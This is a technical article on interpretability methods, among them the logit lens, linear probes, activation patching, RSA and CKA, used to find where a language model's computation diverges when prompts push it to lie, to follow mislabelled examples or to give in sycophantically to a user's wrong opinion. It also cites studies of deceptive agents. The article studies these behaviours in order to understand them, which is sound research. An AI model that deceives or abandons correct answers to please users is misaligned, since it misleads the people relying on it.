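# Locating where honest and misled computations diverge inside a language model

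## Comparing an honest run with a misled one, layer by layer

A language model that answers a factual question correctly will often answer it wrongly when the prompt pushes it towards a false answer, for example with an instruction to lie, a run of mislabelled examples, or a user's mistaken opinion. The question is the same in both prompts, so interpretability researchers can record the model's internal activity on each, compare the recordings layer by layer, and look for where the two computations diverge. Finding that location might let them remove the effect of the misleading prompt without changing the rest of the model's behaviour. Most of the evidence so far comes from open models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters answering short factual questions.

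*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, correctly answers a four-option science question with (D), helium. The researchers then add one sentence in the user's voice, "I believe the answer is (B)", and the model switches to (B), hydrogen. Researchers call this sycophancy, giving up a correct answer to agree with the user. Both prompts end with the opening words of a reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the model's next output has to be a letter.

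A forward pass is one passage of a prompt through the network. An honest run is a forward pass on a prompt that lets the model give its usual answer (here, helium). A misled run is a forward pass on the matched prompt, which pushes the model to give a false answer. The names describe only the prompts and answers, not any intentions the model may have.

### How a prompt becomes an answer

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. In Llama-3.1-8B that vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through 32 layers, and every layer has two parts. Attention heads, 32 to a layer in this model, carry information from earlier token positions to later ones. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector; each adds its output to what is already there. Elhage,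 Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. For one token position the update is

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after $\ell$ layers, $a_\ell$ is the summed output of the next layer's attention heads, and $m_\ell$ is the output of its MLP, which reads the stream after the heads have added to it. The starting value $h_0$ is the token's own vector. After the last layer, $L$, the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$:

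$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_L)$$

A logit is a raw score for one token of the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

In the helium example, the answer letter depends on the stream at a single position, the final opening bracket. The bracket is the same token in both prompts, and Llama encodes word order only inside its attention heads, so $h_0$ at that position is identical in the honest and misled runs. The user's "(B)" comes many tokens earlier, so it can influence the answer only if attention heads carry information from it to the bracket, either directly or through positions in between.

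This architecture makes depth an ordered axis because, within one forward pass, a layer can use only what earlier layers have left behind. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) tests how complete each intermediate state is. The experiment gave SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, one prompt about the capital of Australia and another about the language spoken in France. It replaced the France prompt's entire residual stream with the Australia prompt's at each of the 30 layers in turn. Every time, the model answered "Canberra", with an output distribution exactly equal to that of the Australia prompt. The state at a given depth determines everything that happens after it, so the layers form a true sequence of states.

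In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) decoded a provisional prediction from every layer and found that these predictions tend to converge smoothly on the final one. Layer 12 doesn't necessarily contribute as much to this progress as layer 25, however. Belrose and colleagues also found that the format of the activations drifts with depth, so comparisons usually set layer 12 of the honest run against layer 12 of the misled run, where the format is most likely to match.

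A single position can gain information about the input as the network goes deeper, because attention brings it in from other positions. The bracket at the last position starts with no trace of the user's opinion and acquires one at some depth, which is why so many studies look there. The state as a whole gains no such information. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) observes that a network can only rearrange or lose what it received.

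### Ways of misleading a model

The most direct method is to instruct the model to lie. *Representations in Motion* (2026) compares a model's activations when it is prompted to lie with its activations when it is prompted to be honest. A less explicit method is to give the model false examples. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) placed up to 40 worked examples before each item of a text-classification task and rotated the labels so that, for example, all positive reviews were labelled "negative". The honest prompt had the same kind of examples with the right labels.

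In the helium case, the manipulation is the user's opinion. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same design. It compares a "plain" prompt, which contains a multiple-choice question, with an "opinion-only" prompt, in which the user names a wrong option chosen at random. It also varies the user's claimed expertise and the grammatical person ("I believe", "they believe"). Chen and colleagues add versions in which the user describes hydrogen without naming it, as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars", or only asks "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer.

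Persuasive text and peer pressure usually occur together, but Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) separate them in *Not Just RLHF*. They show a model arguments for a wrong option, written by three other language models, followed by a line stating that all three agree. One variant keeps the arguments but removes the names and the closing line, which leaves persuasion without declared consensus. Another replaces the arguments with deliberately weak ones. They also present the same text as a user's message, as the model's own earlier replies, or as output from a software tool.

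These manipulations differ in what the prompt calls for as well as in strength. A model told to lie is following the prompt when it does so, whereas the user in the helium example wants the right answer but is mistaken about what it is. Rotated labels are ambiguous because a model that follows them has arguably learned the task as the examples define it. Prompts this different may well act at different depths.

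All of them differ from hallucination, in which a model produces a falsehood because it has no right answer available. A model asked for the birthplace of someone its training data never covered may invent a town with or without a misleading prompt, so there is no honest run to compare against. If such questions stayed in the sample, the average "honest" activations would include many that lead to wrong answers, and a weak contrast between conditions might reflect only the model's ignorance.

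For this reason, studies screen their questions. Kumarappan and Mujoo keep a question only if the model gives the correct option a probability above 0.8 without pressure. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), which concerns agents dealing with customers, uses a "knowledge gate" that requires the model to show, before the conversation starts, that it can work out what the customer is entitled to. Chen and colleagues are stricter, because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. They swap the letters of the correct option and each wrong one, then swap the texts, and drop any question on which the model fails to follow the content. Halawi and colleagues are less strict. They conjecture that the model has the right answer because models often do well on such tasks without examples, and they compare accuracies over whole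 datasets.

Chen and colleagues also require that at least one wrong opinion flips the model's answer, and for each question they use the wrong option that sways the model most. On Llama, 32.8 percent of the questions that passed the knowledge screens flipped. A divergence point measured on those questions may not apply to questions where the model reads a wrong opinion and keeps its correct answer.

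### Three events under one word

"The runs diverge at layer 16" can report three different events.

Divergence can mean that the activations differ. At the bracket, they almost certainly differ from the first layer on, since the misled prompt contains extra tokens that the attention heads can draw from. It is more useful to measure how large the difference is relative to a baseline, using tools such as representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA). Even a large difference may have nothing to do with hydrogen, because the added sentence also makes the prompt longer and more conversational.

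Divergence at a layer can mean that a fixed method of reading the activations yields helium in one run and hydrogen in the other. It can also mean that the difference in activations causes the difference in output, so that swapping the activations at that layer between the runs would change the letter the model produces.

The activations must differ between the two runs before either of the other events can occur, because a fixed reading method gives the same result on identical activations and exchanging identical activations changes nothing. Neither of those two events implies the other. An answer can be decodable from activations that later layers don't use, and a difference can steer the output while it is still in a form that no available decoder can read as an answer.

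### Reading a provisional answer with the logit lens

The logit lens is the cheapest way to read an answer from a middle layer. Belrose and colleagues derive it from the update equation. Written from layer $\ell$ onwards, the model's output is

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\text{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1}(a_k + m_k)\Big)$$

and the lens sets the remaining updates to zero:

$$\text{Lens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

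The result is the answer the model would give if it stopped at layer $\ell$. The method needs no training, and it detects the second event, a difference in the decodable answer.

For multiple-choice questions researchers look only at the scores of the four letters, and here small choices matter. Chen and colleagues apply the softmax to those four logits alone, so that a layer with no preference shows about 0.25 for each letter. Wang and colleagues rescale instead:

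$$s(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\text{low}}}{l_{\text{high}} - l_{\text{low}}}$$

where $l_x$ is the logit of option $x$, and $l_{\text{low}}$ and $l_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest of the four letters' logits. (They also add a tiny constant to the denominator, in case all four are equal.) On this scale the leading letter gets a score of practically 1 however narrow its lead, so the measure can magnify trivial preferences in early layers. Wang and colleagues also compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, between the two runs at each layer. They describe it as a shift in the model's representations. Since they compute it on distributions that the logit lens has already decoded, it belongs with the decodable output and is no direct measure of distance between activations.

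One known fault of the lens is that it assumes middle layers already use the last layer's format. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found it systematically skewed towards certain tokens, by around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, and in two other models its top guess was often just the input token. To correct this, they developed the tuned lens, which trains a small correction for each layer, $\text{Lens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$, to match the model's own final output. A different limitation matters more for misled runs. Chen and colleagues point out that the lens detects an answer only once it is aligned with the directions that $W_U$ converts into letters. If the stream at the bracket contains something like "the option the user prefers", which later layers will resolve into (B), the lens won't detect it at that stage, even though the user's preference is already influencing the stream.

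### Reading other properties with a linear probe

A linear probe drops the requirement that information be output-ready. It is a simple classifier trained on the activations of one layer:

$$p(y \mid h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W h_\ell + b)$$

Here $y$ can be any label the researcher chooses, such as the correct letter, the user's letter, or whether a statement is true. Alain and Bengio introduced such probes for image classifiers. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, because they take readings without affecting the computation.

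With paired runs, researchers commonly train the probe on honest runs, freeze it, and apply it to misled ones. Kumarappan and Mujoo compare the probe's accuracy on the correct letter with the chance level of 25 percent. If accuracy falls to about 25 percent, the push has blurred the signal. If it falls well below, the direction that indicated the right answer now indicates a wrong one, which they call substitution. Like the lens, the probe detects a difference in what is decodable, but it can do so earlier because it learns the format each layer uses.

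That flexibility is also a weakness, because a probe can read information that the rest of the network doesn't use. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) gives an example in which a layer stores the same fact twice, as $h = (y, y)$. The probe reads the first copy and the rest of the network uses the second, so the probe is perfectly accurate even though the copy it reads has no effect on the output. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception* finds that a customer's entitlement remains readable in Qwen3.5-27B under deceptive framing, but declines to conclude that the signal represents a belief or causes the deceptive reply.

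### Testing for a cause with activation patching

To find out whether a difference affects the output, a researcher has to intervene. Activation patching does this by copying an activation from one run into another. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as two prompts and three forward passes. For the helium question, the researcher first runs the honest prompt and saves the stream at the bracket after every layer. The researcher then runs the misled prompt and records the ordinary wrong answer. In the third pass, the researcher runs the misled prompt again, but at one chosen layer $\ell$ overwrites the bracket's stream with the saved honest version and lets the remaining layers continue. The researcher repeats this for each layer.

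The usual score is the normalized logit difference. Let $\Delta = \text{logit}(D) - \text{logit}(B)$, the margin of helium over hydrogen. Then

$$\bar{\Delta}(\ell) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(\ell) - \Delta_{\text{misled}}}{\Delta_{\text{honest}} - \Delta_{\text{misled}}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch recovered nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the honest margin. Suppose the margin is 4 in the honest run and −3 in the misled run, and a patch at some layer raises it to −1.6. The patch recovers 1.4 of the 7-point gap, so the score is 0.2. The model still outputs (B), so a count of right and wrong answers would not show the effect.

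Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer logit differences to probabilities for a related reason. Each layer adds to the stream, and these additions translate fairly directly into changes in the logits, whereas the same gain of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, a patch that damages the model can raise the logit difference just by lowering the logit of the favoured wrong answer, so they advise checking the individual logits too. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) likewise found that the choice of metric and method can change the interpretation. Kumarappan and Mujoo score their patches by the probability of the correct answer, so their recovery figures and those of Chen and colleagues are on different scales.

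The direction of copying also matters. Copying an activation from the honest run into the misled one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the right answer, while copying from the misled run into the honest one tests whether the honest activation was necessary for keeping that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. If two attention heads both carry the user's opinion and either alone can make the answer wrong, restoring one of them in the misled run doesn't correct the answer, but corrupting one in the honest run is enough to make it wrong.

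### Why the last layer always restores the answer

Sweeping a patch through the layers gives a curve, and the arithmetic fixes both of its ends in advance. At layer 0 the bracket's vector is the same in both runs, so the patch changes nothing and $\bar{\Delta}(0) = 0$. At layer $L$ the only remaining steps are the normalisation and the multiplication by $W_U$, and for the next token both act on the last position alone. Overwriting $h_L$ there with the honest version therefore gives

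$$W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_L^{\text{honest}}) = \text{logits}_{\text{honest}}$$

and $\bar{\Delta}(L) = 1$ exactly. This would hold for any two prompts that end in the same token and receive different answers. It involves no fact about how the opinion worked.

Jiang reports this effect in Mamba-130M, a model with a different architecture that also has an additive stream. Patching after the last of its 24 blocks recovered 1.000 of the gap with no variation, which Jiang treats as a check that the code works. Patching after the block before it is more informative because a layer of computation still follows. Wang and colleagues patch where their KL measure peaks, which in Llama-3.1-8B is layer 32, the last layer (layer 31 in Chen and colleagues' numbering, which starts at 0). Replacing the answer position's state there reproduces the honest run's output, so the recovery cannot show that the sycophancy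 originates in that layer.

Near-complete recovery at a somewhat earlier layer is only slightly more informative. As Heimersheim and Nanda note, a patched activation was computed from clean versions of everything before it. A high score at layer 25 could therefore reflect computation that happened at layer 14.

The informative part of the curve is the layer where it rises above zero. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which patches prompts that forbid a particular word, found that patching had no effect from layers 0 to 17, and explains that later layers can still read the instruction from other positions. Similarly, if the bracket is patched at layer 3, the heads in the following layers copy the user's opinion into it again. Restoration begins at the depth where the bracket has already received enough of the opinion, and the remaining layers will not copy all of it a second time. If the researcher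 had patched every position at once, as in the Canberra experiment, the score would be 1 at every layer and the curve would give no information about depth.

A patch into the misled helium run could work by supplying "helium" or by removing the opinion, and the onset alone doesn't distinguish the two. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) patched the last position between pairs of retrieval tasks and found a middle band of layers where the patch transferred the request before it had become an answer, so the model carried out one prompt's request on the other prompt's text. To separate the two possibilities in the helium run, Chen and colleagues built a control prompt with no opinion and with the letters of helium and hydrogen swapped. The model correctly answers (B), so its letter changes from (D) to (B), as it does under pressure. Patching the original honest run into this one can restore (D) only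 once the stream carries the answer itself. If restoration begins at an earlier layer in the misled run than in the relabelled one, the layers in between hold the opinion but not yet the answer.

Even then, the layer where the two runs start to diverge shows only when the effect of the suggestion reaches the last position, the bracket. The model may have processed "I believe the answer is (B)" many layers earlier, at the tokens of that sentence.

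## Measuring how far two sets of activations differ

At each layer, the helium question gives one pair of activations at the bracket, one from the honest run and one from the misled run. To measure divergence over a dataset, researchers collect such pairs for $n$ questions or statements and stack them into two matrices, $X$ for the honest run and $Y$ for the misled run. Rows $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the vectors for the same item at the same layer and token position. A similarity measure reduces the two matrices to one number, and repeating the calculation at every layer shows how that number changes with depth.

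Different measures detect different kinds of change. RSA and CKA, two of the most popular, can stay at their maximum similarity score even when the activations for true and false statements swap places.

### Comparing each activation with its counterpart

The simplest measure is the cosine similarity of each pair, averaged over the items:

$$\cos(x_i, y_i) = \frac{x_i \cdot y_i}{\|x_i\|\,\|y_i\|}$$

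Cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on length, so if every vector in the misled run were double its counterpart in the honest run, the similarity would still be 1. The paired distance $\|x_i - y_i\|$ would be greater than zero.

Raw cosines are hard to interpret in language models because activations lie in a narrow cone, so any two of them share a large common component. This component can hide large differences. The vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have a cosine of −1, but adding 100 to the second coordinate of both raises it to 0.9998. For this reason, *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026), which compared word associations in eight models with the models' hidden states, subtracted the mean vector at each layer before taking cosines.

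### Comparing tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, wanted to compare brain scans with computational models, but there was no obvious way to match a point in a scan with a unit in a model. They compared the relations among stimuli instead. For two runs of a language model, the method first computes the distance between every pair of items within each run:

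$$D^X_{ij} = d(x_i, x_j), \qquad D^Y_{ij} = d(y_i, y_j)$$

Each table is symmetric with zeros on its diagonal, so its upper triangle holds all the information. RSA is the Spearman correlation, a correlation of ranks, between the two upper triangles:

$$\text{RSA}(X,Y) = \rho_S\big(\text{upper}(D^X),\ \text{upper}(D^Y)\big)$$

The distance $d$ may be Euclidean or the correlation distance, which is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between the entries of two vectors. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend comparing the ranks of the distances because there is rarely reason to expect the two sets of distances to be linearly related. With ranks, RSA ignores any stretching of the distances that preserves their order.

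Centered kernel alignment, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks, works on similar lines. After subtracting each column's mean from $X$ and $Y$, linear CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1. The numerator equals the sum of $(x_i \cdot x_j)(y_i \cdot y_j)$ over all pairs of items, so CKA also compares one table of relations with another, using dot products in place of distances. Neither measure ever sets $x_i$ directly against $y_i$. They do differ on stretching: *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that a distortion which preserves the order of all distances can still change CKA.

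Kornblith and colleagues wanted a similarity index that would not change when activations were rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled. Two networks trained from different starting points can learn much the same thing along different axes, so a useful comparison between them should ignore the axes. But an honest run and a misled run use the same weights, so their axes already match. A later layer that reads truth from one direction in the honest run reads it from the same direction in the misled run. A rotation of the activations between the two runs can therefore change the model's answer, even though the index would ignore it.

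### A reversal that leaves RSA and CKA at 1

A simple example has two true statements and two false ones, each with a two-coordinate activation. In the honest run, the first coordinate is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second encodes something unrelated, such as topic. The misled run flips the sign of the first coordinate.

| Statement | Honest | Misled |
|---|---|---|
| True 1 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
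| True 2 | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| False 1 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| False 2 | (−1, 2) | (1, 2) |

Within the honest run the six Euclidean distances are 2, 2, 2.83, 2.83, 2 and 2. Within the misled run they are the same six numbers in the same order, so RSA is 1. For CKA, subtracting the column means (0 and 1 in both runs) gives

$$X^\top X = Y^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y^\top X = \begin{pmatrix}-4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

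The numerator is 16 + 16 = 32 and the denominator is $\sqrt{32}\times\sqrt{32} = 32$, so CKA is also 1. The flip appears only as a minus sign, which squaring removes.

The truth direction does register the flip. At a given layer it is the mean activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones:

$$t_X = \bar{x}_{\text{true}} - \bar{x}_{\text{false}}, \qquad t_Y = \bar{y}_{\text{true}} - \bar{y}_{\text{false}}$$

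Here $t_X = (2, 0)$ and $t_Y = (-2, 0)$, and their cosine is −1. This flip is an extreme case of the rotation that researchers have observed in real models. The cosine has limitations too, because it ignores the distance between the true and false means. A misled run with $t_Y = (0.02, 0)$ would have a cosine of 1 with $t_X$ although it barely separates true from false. The measure also depends on a balanced dataset. If the true statements mention cities more often than the false ones do, both truth directions contain a "cities" component, which keeps their cosine high even if the model represents truth differently in the two runs.

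RSA can be repaired by putting both runs into one distance table. The part that compares honest rows with misled columns is:

| | Misled true 1 | Misled true 2 | Misled false 1 | Misled false 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest true 1 | 2 | 2.83 | 0 | 2 |
| Honest true 2 | 2.83 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Honest false 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Honest false 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.83 | 2 |

Every true statement in one run coincides with a false statement in the other. The average distance across runs is 2.41 between statements with the same truth value and 1 between statements with opposite values. If the misleading prompt had changed nothing, the zeros would lie on the diagonal and the two averages would be swapped.

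Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, turn a table of this kind into a score, counterfactual RSA. They designed it to compare two models, one of which receives altered inputs, but one model can fill both roles, with the misleading prompt as the alteration:

$$\text{CF-RSA} = \rho_S\big(D^X_{ij},\ d(x_i, y_j)\big), \quad i \neq j$$

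CF-RSA uses correlation distance, which is uninformative for vectors with two entries. With Euclidean distance instead, CF-RSA is 1 if the misled run changes nothing and 0 under the flip.

### A shift that changes distance but not truth

Now suppose that a misled run adds the same vector, (0, 4), to every honest activation. A change of wording alone could have an effect like this. The true and false statements still differ by exactly (2, 0), but every paired distance is now 4, twice what it was under the flip, and the average cosine falls to 0.60. On a raw distance curve, this harmless change would therefore look larger than the flip.

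Adding the same vector to every activation in a set doesn't change the Euclidean distances among them, so RSA with Euclidean distances between the original and shifted sets is 1. CKA is also 1, because its centring removes any translation of the whole set, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes. RSA with correlation distance can be lower, because adding the vector can change the items' correlations with each other.

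This shift also affects the joint table, lowering CF-RSA to 0.21. Subtracting each run's own mean before building the table restores CF-RSA to 1 for the shift and leaves it at 0 for the flip.

This centring can remove something important, though. If the constant vector is (−3, 0), all four statements land on the side that meant "false" in the honest run, and a linear probe trained on honest activations would call every one of them false. RSA, CKA and the truth-direction cosine would all still be 1. It therefore makes sense to report the shift along the honest truth direction separately:

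$$s = \frac{(\bar{y} - \bar{x}) \cdot t_X}{\|t_X\|}$$

This is 0 for the shift (0, 4) and −3 for the shift (−3, 0).

### Comparing provisional answers

If $P$ is the honest run's logit-lens distribution at a layer and $Q$ the misled run's, the KL divergence between them is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

where $v$ ranges over the possible tokens, or over the four answer letters. It is 0 when the distributions agree, and exchanging $P$ and $Q$ generally changes its value.

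In the worked example, a toy output map could give the word "true" a logit equal to the first coordinate and "false" the negative of that. The probability of "true" would then be 0.88 for an honest true statement and 0.12 for the flipped version, and the divergence would be 1.52. If the output map read only the second coordinate, the divergence would be 0 despite the reversal.

KL divergence also rises when the model's confidence changes but its answer doesn't. If the probability of helium drops from 0.97 to 0.40, with the rest shared equally among the other three options, the divergence is 0.77 and the model still answers helium.

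| Measure | Flip | Shift by (0, 4) | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean paired cosine | −0.2 | 0.60 | Vector length |
| Mean paired distance | 2 | 4 | Which direction the change takes |
| RSA, Euclidean | 1 | 1 | Rotation, reflection, common shifts, order-preserving stretching |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | Rotation, reflection, common shifts, overall scale |
| Truth-direction cosine | −1 | 1 | Common shifts, size of the true–false gap |
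| KL through the toy output map | 1.52 | 0 | Whatever the output map does not read |

### What a CKA curve can hide in practice

The same ambiguities arise with real prompts. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) ran 100 queries through 17 models, with and without each of 20 system prompts (the instructions that precede a user's message). They computed CKA at each layer over the tokens of each query, and counted a layer as altered if the average fell below 0.95. In the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, prompts that assigned a persona altered 50.3 percent of layers on average. Safety instructions altered 7.3 percent, only slightly more than the 4.9 percent altered by near-empty prompts. Yet a linear probe identified the category of prompt at every layer with more than 85 percent accuracy, compared with 21 percent by chance.

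Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode safety prompts without restructuring their computation. A simpler possibility is that the prompts add a constant vector for each category. The probe would easily detect that vector because it was trained on differences between prompted and unprompted activations, while CKA would remove it by centring.

They also find that the CKA curves for restrictive safety prompts and for a permissive one ("You have no restrictions") correlate at 0.997, and infer that the two engage near-identical pathways. Their own mathematics undercuts this inference. They write the prompted activations as $Y = X + E$ and show that the first-order terms in $E$ cancel, so the leading term of $1 - \text{CKA}$ is quadratic in $E$. Replacing $E$ with $-E$ doesn't change that term, so two prompts that push the activations in opposite directions by the same small amount would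 give almost identical curves. A perturbation one tenth as large also lowers CKA by only about one hundredth as much, so a CKA curve can look flat at layers where the runs have already begun to separate.

CKA can also report a large change where little has happened. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that moving one subset of the items far enough can sharply lower the score. In the worked example, moving the false statements ever further from the true ones lowers CKA towards 0.71, although true and false become easier to separate. The fall is steeper with more dimensions. When Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away, CKA dropped below 0.2, although the arrangement inside each cube stayed the same. They also altered an image classifier's activations until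 CKA was about 0, while a single linear classifier remained over 90 percent accurate on both the original and altered activations. Moving one point out of 10,000 far enough could also lower CKA drastically.

Misleading prompts could easily produce a change of this sort, since they tend to change the model's answers to only some questions. A few extreme activations could also dominate a curve, and recomputing it without them would help check for this. Davari and colleagues also retrained the image network to give its first and last layers a high CKA, and its accuracy fell only from 85.9 to 85.4 percent. They advise using CKA alongside other measures.

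CKA also depends on sample size and noise. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that standard CKA approaches 1, even for unrelated random matrices, as the number of coordinates grows relative to the number of items. Independent random vectors in a high-dimensional space are all nearly perpendicular, so any two random sets have much the same table of relations. A comparison using a few hundred questions and Llama's 4,096 coordinates is at risk of this bias, and a debiased version of CKA is available. Irrelevant noise lowers CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives this effect for strong noise in one of two otherwise identical representations.

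### Controls for a similarity curve

A curve of honest against misled activations needs a baseline, and the most useful one is a neutral paraphrase. For the helium question, this could be a prompt in which the user adds a sentence of similar length and tone that favours no answer. If $\delta(A, B)$ is any of the dissimilarities above, the quantity of interest at each layer is

$$\text{excess}(\ell) = \delta_\ell(\text{honest}, \text{misled}) - \delta_\ell(\text{honest}, \text{paraphrase})$$

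A shift caused by conversational wording should appear in both terms and largely cancel. Several paraphrases are better than one because any single sentence has its own quirks.

The prompts should also match in length, and researchers should read the activations at the same token in the same role, such as the opening bracket of the answer. Averaging over all tokens would include activations from the added sentence itself in the misled average. Usama and Chang argue that length doesn't explain their results, because their safety prompts averaged 15.0 tokens and their persona prompts 13.8. They also found a correlation of 0.40 between length and the share of altered layers, but with a p-value of 0.505, this test is too weak to settle whether length explains the results.

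A noise ceiling is the highest similarity one could expect if the misleading content had no effect. Nili and colleagues estimate it for brain data by comparing each subject's distance table with the average over subjects, once with that subject included (an upper bound) and once without (a lower bound). A language model has no comparable measurement noise, because repeating a prompt gives practically the same activations. The relevant variation comes from the choice of wording and questions, so one can write several neutral versions of each question, split them in half, and compare the halves. Usama and Chang report a split-half CKA of 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003, for identical prompts. They say their 0.95 threshold is about 300 standard deviations below that, but by these figures the gap is about 16. A ceiling from identical prompts also leaves out ordinary variation in wording,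 so their near-empty prompts are a fairer baseline.

Permutation tests show whether a result could have arisen by chance, if the shuffling matches the question. The standard RSA test shuffles the item labels of one table, moving rows and columns together, and recomputes the correlation many times. It must shuffle items rather than individual distances because the distances aren't independent. With 100 statements there are 4,950 distances, and each statement contributes to 99 of them. Nili and colleagues' toolbox requires at least 20 items.

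This test checks whether two tables are related at all. Honest and misled tables built from the same questions almost always are, so a significant result means little. To test the excess, one can randomly swap the "misled" and "paraphrase" labels within each question and recompute the excess, since the labels would be interchangeable if only the wording mattered. Picking a divergence point from the resulting curve requires further rules, because the largest of 32 differences will often look large by chance.

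### RSA on corrupted reasoning chains

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) applied RSA to clean and corrupted versions of the same text. They gave three models of 6.7 to 9 billion parameters worked solutions to bracket-matching, logic and arithmetic problems. To corrupt a solution, they falsified one step, for example changing the 30 in "15 × 2 = 30 eggs" to 32, and deleted the steps after it. They kept only corruptions that differed from the original by at most two tokens and remained reasonably fluent, and wrote paraphrases as controls. They computed the distance tables using correlation distance, over a sliding window of three tokens at the middle layer.

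They also measured how much the corruption affected the answer. They took the correct answer's lead over its strongest rival, in standardised logits, and calculated the percentage of that lead the corruption removed. A score of 100 means the corruption eliminated the lead, and a negative score means it increased the lead.

On the logic problems, RSA between clean and corrupted chains was similar across the three models (0.18 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.25 for Gemma-2-9B), but the effects on the answer differed widely. The effect was 84.3 for DeepSeek (a large loss of confidence), 20.6 for Llama (a modest loss) and −52.5 for Gemma (a substantial gain).

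Ye and colleagues also found that corrupting a step affected the answer most when the step was about 70 to 85 percent of the way through the chain. The effect dropped sharply for later steps, while RSA stayed roughly level. They take this to mean that the models keep tracking the logic of the problem without using it. The RSA results don't adequately support that reading. Most of the comparisons found no significant change in RSA, which is weak evidence that nothing changed, and a reversal like the one in the worked example could leave the table of distances stable. They also computed RSA only at the middle layer, so the results can't show at which layer the computations diverge.

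### Neighbourhoods and counterfactuals

In a set of mixed factual questions, most of the distances separate one topic from another. A question about helium and one about the French Revolution will be far apart in both runs, and thousands of such pairs can hold RSA up while the small distances between a true statement and its false twin change completely. Wu and Khosla's neighbourhood-weighted RSA addresses this. It ranks all distances once, as usual, and then computes a weighted correlation of the ranks:

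$$\text{NW-RSA} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,\tilde{u}_{ij}\,\tilde{v}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,\tilde{u}_{ij}^2\ \sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,\tilde{v}_{ij}^2}}$$

where $\tilde{u}_{ij}$ and $\tilde{v}_{ij}$ are the ranks in the two tables minus their weighted means. In the simplest version, $W_{ij}$ is 1 if either item is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours in either table, and 0 otherwise. With $k = n - 1$ every pair counts and the result is ordinary RSA.

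Wu and Khosla simulated 20 points in five clusters, keeping the clusters' centres fixed and shuffling the points within each cluster. Ordinary RSA was 0.93, while the neighbourhood version with $k = 1$ was −0.16. They found a similar gap when they compared 16 language models on ordinary web text. Ordinary RSA averaged about 0.53, but the neighbourhood version averaged only about 0.10 when the neighbourhoods covered 0.5 percent of the sentences. Weighting doesn't solve the reflection problem. The flip leaves the two distance tables identical, so any weighting that retains some variation in distance still gives 1.

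Counterfactual RSA is more relevant to misled runs because it compares across conditions. Wu and Khosla gave one model the original sentences and the other model versions with a changed meaning. Swapping who did what to whom, or reversing the order of two sentences, barely lowered the score. Changing the logical scope, for example from "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" to "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel", lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18. In a separate test, giving one model a paraphrase lowered ordinary RSA only from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling the words lowered it to 0.22.

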